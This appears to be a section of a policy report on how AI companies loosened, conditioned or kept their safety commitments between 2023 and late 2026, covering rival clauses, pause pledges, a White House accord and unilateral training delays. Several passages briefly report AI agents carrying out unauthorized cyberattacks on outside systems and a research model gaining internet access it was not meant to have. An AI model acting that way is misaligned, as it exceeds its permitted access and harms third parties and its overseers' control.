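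Some steps toward an agreement don't require either side to slow down first. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use talks planned for September 2026 to share their concerns about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of its development. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline wouldn't restrain either side, but each report would give the other side evidence about the danger, and a follower might stop when it catches up only if it believes in that danger.

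## What AI companies did between 2023 and December 2026

The industry's record offers a test of these mechanisms, though a messier one than a laboratory experiment. If a refusing minority causes unravelling, companies should loosen their safeguards after some developer ignores the norm, and they should cite that developer as a reason. If rivalry among the leaders is responsible, the loosening should spread among companies that compete closely. A company could also change its conduct because of a government order or contract, or because an accident changes its view of the danger. But companies choose which reasons to publish, and citing pressure from competitors makes them look better than citing a wish for more revenue.

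### Promises to stop

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that people inside and outside the company would test their models before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities a company considers too dangerous and what it will do about them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, and they made no exception for what rivals did.

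Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. OpenAI published its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This is roughly how Amodei thinks good practice spreads, although the British government had also asked leading companies for safety policies before its own summit in November 2023.

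France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu) promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but still hadn't done so by mid-2026. They come close to being the small group of unconstrained developers this report asks about, but Anthropic named neither of them when it explained why it was loosening its own policy.

### Clauses about rivals

AI companies soon attached conditions to their promises. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in a new footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework,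 published the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than those already available could fall below that level.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It was the last of the four to let rivals' conduct affect its requirements, and it attached more conditions than the others, though The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) singles it out for this clause. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the danger, and to stay more protective than the rival.

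OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, so the rival's safeguards determine the minimum for OpenAI's. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 20 and a rival launches at 4. OpenAI could drop from 20 to 5, and so could any other company with the same clause. The other conditions might prevent so large a cut, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

In January 2025, while the companies were writing these clauses, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no safety framework, published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model. Given the timing, the release may have prompted the clauses from Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. But Anthropic's footnote came before R1, and the clauses describe a hypothetical rival rather than DeepSeek. Like the Zurich students with their contribution tables, the companies were stating in advance what they would do if somebody else contributed nothing.

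### A refuser who had not yet appeared

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and gave the condition about rivals a much larger role. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

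Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore weakened its promise in response to a refusal to pause that it expected but had not yet encountered.

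As in the coordination games, the possibility that a competitor would refuse to hold back was enough for a company to ease its own restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That concern is about the other leading companies, and hardly about Mistral.

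How much of Anthropic's promise survived depends on its position in the race. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the February version, in which Anthropic promised to delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every company adopted that condition, it could bind only a company that was well ahead of all the others, so in a close race it would bind nobody. Anthropic also made commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations, which requires being able to check.

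Some of the policy doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against helping people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, and to publish reports on the risks of its models. These plans work like the minimum contribution in the token game. In April, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Any company has that freedom, and knowing that Anthropic has it doesn't help a rival work out whether it can safely slow down.

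There is some dispute about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter concedes that an early account of such commitments never explicitly promised a unilateral pause, but thinks it would be strange to read it as "we will delay unless others don't". Anthropic's description of its old policy supports the commenter's reading. But Anthropic had already made an exception in the October 2024 footnote, and the rewrite extended it sixteen months later.

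### When the government was the one pushing

At about the same time, Anthropic lost business over a different norm when it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios reported.

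The government, as a customer, punished Anthropic for holding back. OpenAI gained without having to do anything reckless and said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, so the episode does not clearly show a less careful rival displacing a more careful company. Ordinary customers favored Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

The government sometimes slowed companies down. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Companies had to weigh their rivals' conduct and also guess whether the government would punish them for being too cautious or not cautious enough.

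### The review of July 2026

The index is the fullest assessment of what happened to the promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers saw the same loophole in all the developers' frameworks: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

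The four companies retreated from their commitments to different degrees. Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, told Krishan (*The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026) that Anthropic would now consider a pause only if its competitors did the same, and that OpenAI had attached similar conditions. She said Google DeepMind and Meta had voided their commitments entirely.

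OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their conditions about a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite can't have caused them, though it may have made it easier for the two companies to leave them in place. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks across the industry, which is too simple given those dates. If the reviewer were right, the company that started the norm would have done more to unravel it than any company that had refused it, much like the prominent hubs in the network models.

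The pattern is better evidence of rivalry among the leaders, since the four companies that retreated also received the four highest grades. It isn't conclusive, because a company can only weaken a pledge it has made, and DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry's approach to risk. Their grades are judgments, but anyone can check the wording changes against the companies' documents.

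Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everybody is itself a danger. A company that sincerely holds this view would still be an unconstrained developer under a norm against releasing dangerous weights.

### From an employees' letter to a plan

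Between the spring and the autumn, the leading companies began asking for restraint that would bind all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute was unimpressed. A pause would have required several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms they could verify. No company offered to go first. Each was waiting for the others, and large groups did worst in laboratory experiments under that condition.

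In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatories. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That is a good reason to sign if each company would slow down once it expected the others to (a coordination game), but a poor one if each would still gain by racing ahead (a prisoner's dilemma).

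That month, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry polices its own brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before deployment. Those talks had begun before the September alarms.

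On September 12, Amodei published his three-step plan. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which partly answers the complaint that nobody would go first. The other two steps still depended on others' cooperation.

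He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out their unauthorized cyberattacks. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Neither reason involves a company that rejects restraint, so new evidence explains the essay better than a minority of such companies does. In this case, one company's accident made a competitor want more caution.

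Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly endorsed the plan, but they didn't have to slow down until others joined. Two months earlier, the reviewers had given Musk's company, xAI, a failing grade and found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

### Meta says no

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the most prominent chief executive to reject a coordinated slowdown. A few days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safe training requires, and can do so on its own. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also cited the "significant liability" companies face if their models cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, without calling for everyone else to do so first.

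In terms of the token game, Zuckerberg denies that there is a dilemma, because if carelessness hurts the careless company enough, each company will be careful on its own. This is plausible for a product that leaks customers' messages, but it fails for a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could launch a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $200 billion, but the company's is at most $10 billion. The company would have no financial reason to accept a delay that cost it $50 billion, even if the delay removed the danger completely.

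Meta was not generally an unconstrained developer. Its delay of Muse lasted longer than any that Anthropic or OpenAI announced that autumn, though holding back a product is different from holding back a more capable model. Zuckerberg also argued that companies should commit most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. If auditors could verify such a commitment, it would resemble the plan to pace AI by reallocating computing power. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had also signed the employees' statement in July.

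No single ranking of the American companies from constrained to unconstrained fits all the norms:

| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Pledge to pause | Coordinated slowdown, September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Weakened | Proposed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | Weakened | Endorsed it | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | Voided | Endorsed it | Signed, through Google |
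| Meta | D+ | Voided | Rejected it | Signed |
| xAI | F | No procedure for acting on its thresholds | Endorsed it | Signed |

Meta's refusal is the closest thing on record to an experiment on whether one company can unravel safety norms. Meta is large and well funded, and Zuckerberg publicly rejected a proposed norm in a post. Over the next eleven weeks, OpenAI temporarily halted its most advanced training and Anthropic postponed its next model. This is only one case over a short period, and the other companies had not yet adopted the norm that Meta rejected. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one open refusal is enough to make safety norms collapse.

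### An accord that everyone could sign

The White House did not want a slowdown either. Basu reports that President Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and that he promised on September 29 not to "stifle" the technology. That day, he brought the companies' leaders together to sign the accord that he called morally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

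The accord is one page long and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". Trump praised the companies' self-policing, and his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only a start.

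Treaty models would predict roughly this result, since a modest requirement attracts members that a strict one would drive away. Meta and the president would probably not have supported an accord that required a slowdown. The accord did keep everyone committed to a norm of outside checking, which may turn out to matter because the stricter agreements lack verification. Government policy explains the accord's contents better than any company's refusal does. The White House hosted the negotiation, so a limit on speed would have had little chance even if Zuckerberg had wanted one.

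The accord's weakness showed the same day. While Altman was giving a speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rule aimed only at companies that reject safety norms would not have covered OpenAI, which had a safety framework and signed the accord.

### Pauses without an agreement

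OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its competitors. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, which covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI kept training suspended while it dealt with the problem.

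OpenAI most likely paused the second time because of its own incident. The race models barely allow for this behavior, because in most of them a disaster either ends a company's race or doesn't happen. After a near miss, a company can revise its estimate of the danger while it can still act. However, eleven days is a short pause, and it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year.

In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and was not prompted by an incident or a credible fear of one. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays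 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). These steps were in addition to its 14-day wait before using new models in research.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But Lifland estimated that such a delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If research continues in the meantime, the delay also sets the company back by less than half its lead. Moving 100 researchers could slow the company more. The delay may also cost Anthropic sales. The company had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement, and investors were waiting for the next model.

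Anthropic probably took the November steps both because of the evidence that persuaded Amodei in September and because it wanted to lead by example. Amodei presents them as first steps towards rules that he wants Congress to impose on everyone. Anthropic acted while Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown and xAI had a failing grade, and it didn't make the delay conditional on what either company did.

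Companies had therefore loosened their written promises in 2025 and early 2026, then practised more restraint in the second half of 2026. The two are compatible because the restraint the leaders added was less risky for them than the promise they gave up. A promise to stop at a danger threshold could ruin a company if its rivals continued, and nobody knows in advance how long the stop would last. With a six-week delay, a company knows beforehand how much it stands to lose.

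### Do calls for restraint serve the leaders?

Critics say the leading companies made the appeals of 2026 because they want to keep their lead. Global Times made this charge about America as a whole, and Amodei acknowledges that critics in the US accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that protect it from competitors.

The charge that safety measures protect leading companies is partly right, because a coordinated slowdown can extend a leader's advantage. If a company is three months behind and every company halves its speed, it needs six months instead of three to reach the point where the leader is today, and the leader sells the better product for longer. Testing rules can also favor large companies, which have more revenue to cover the fixed cost. In its policy, Anthropic does ask regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

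The charge is much weaker against unilateral steps, because a company that delays alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The dispute with the Defense Department is a fair example, although the rush of app downloads shows that a reputation for restraint can also attract users. An appeal can be correct about the danger even if it benefits the company that makes it.

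Lobbying is a better test of motives than essays, because laws would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, argues that the companies created the race by resisting regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. By December, Amodei was asking for such laws, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Support for the idea of slowing down had been much warmer in September.

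Anthropic gave its critics grounds for attack by preparing draft federal legislation, later leaked, that would have overridden state AI laws. On December 7, Amodei admitted that the override was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation and said it would support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, waiting periods, and powers to delay or block dangerous releases. He wanted federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.
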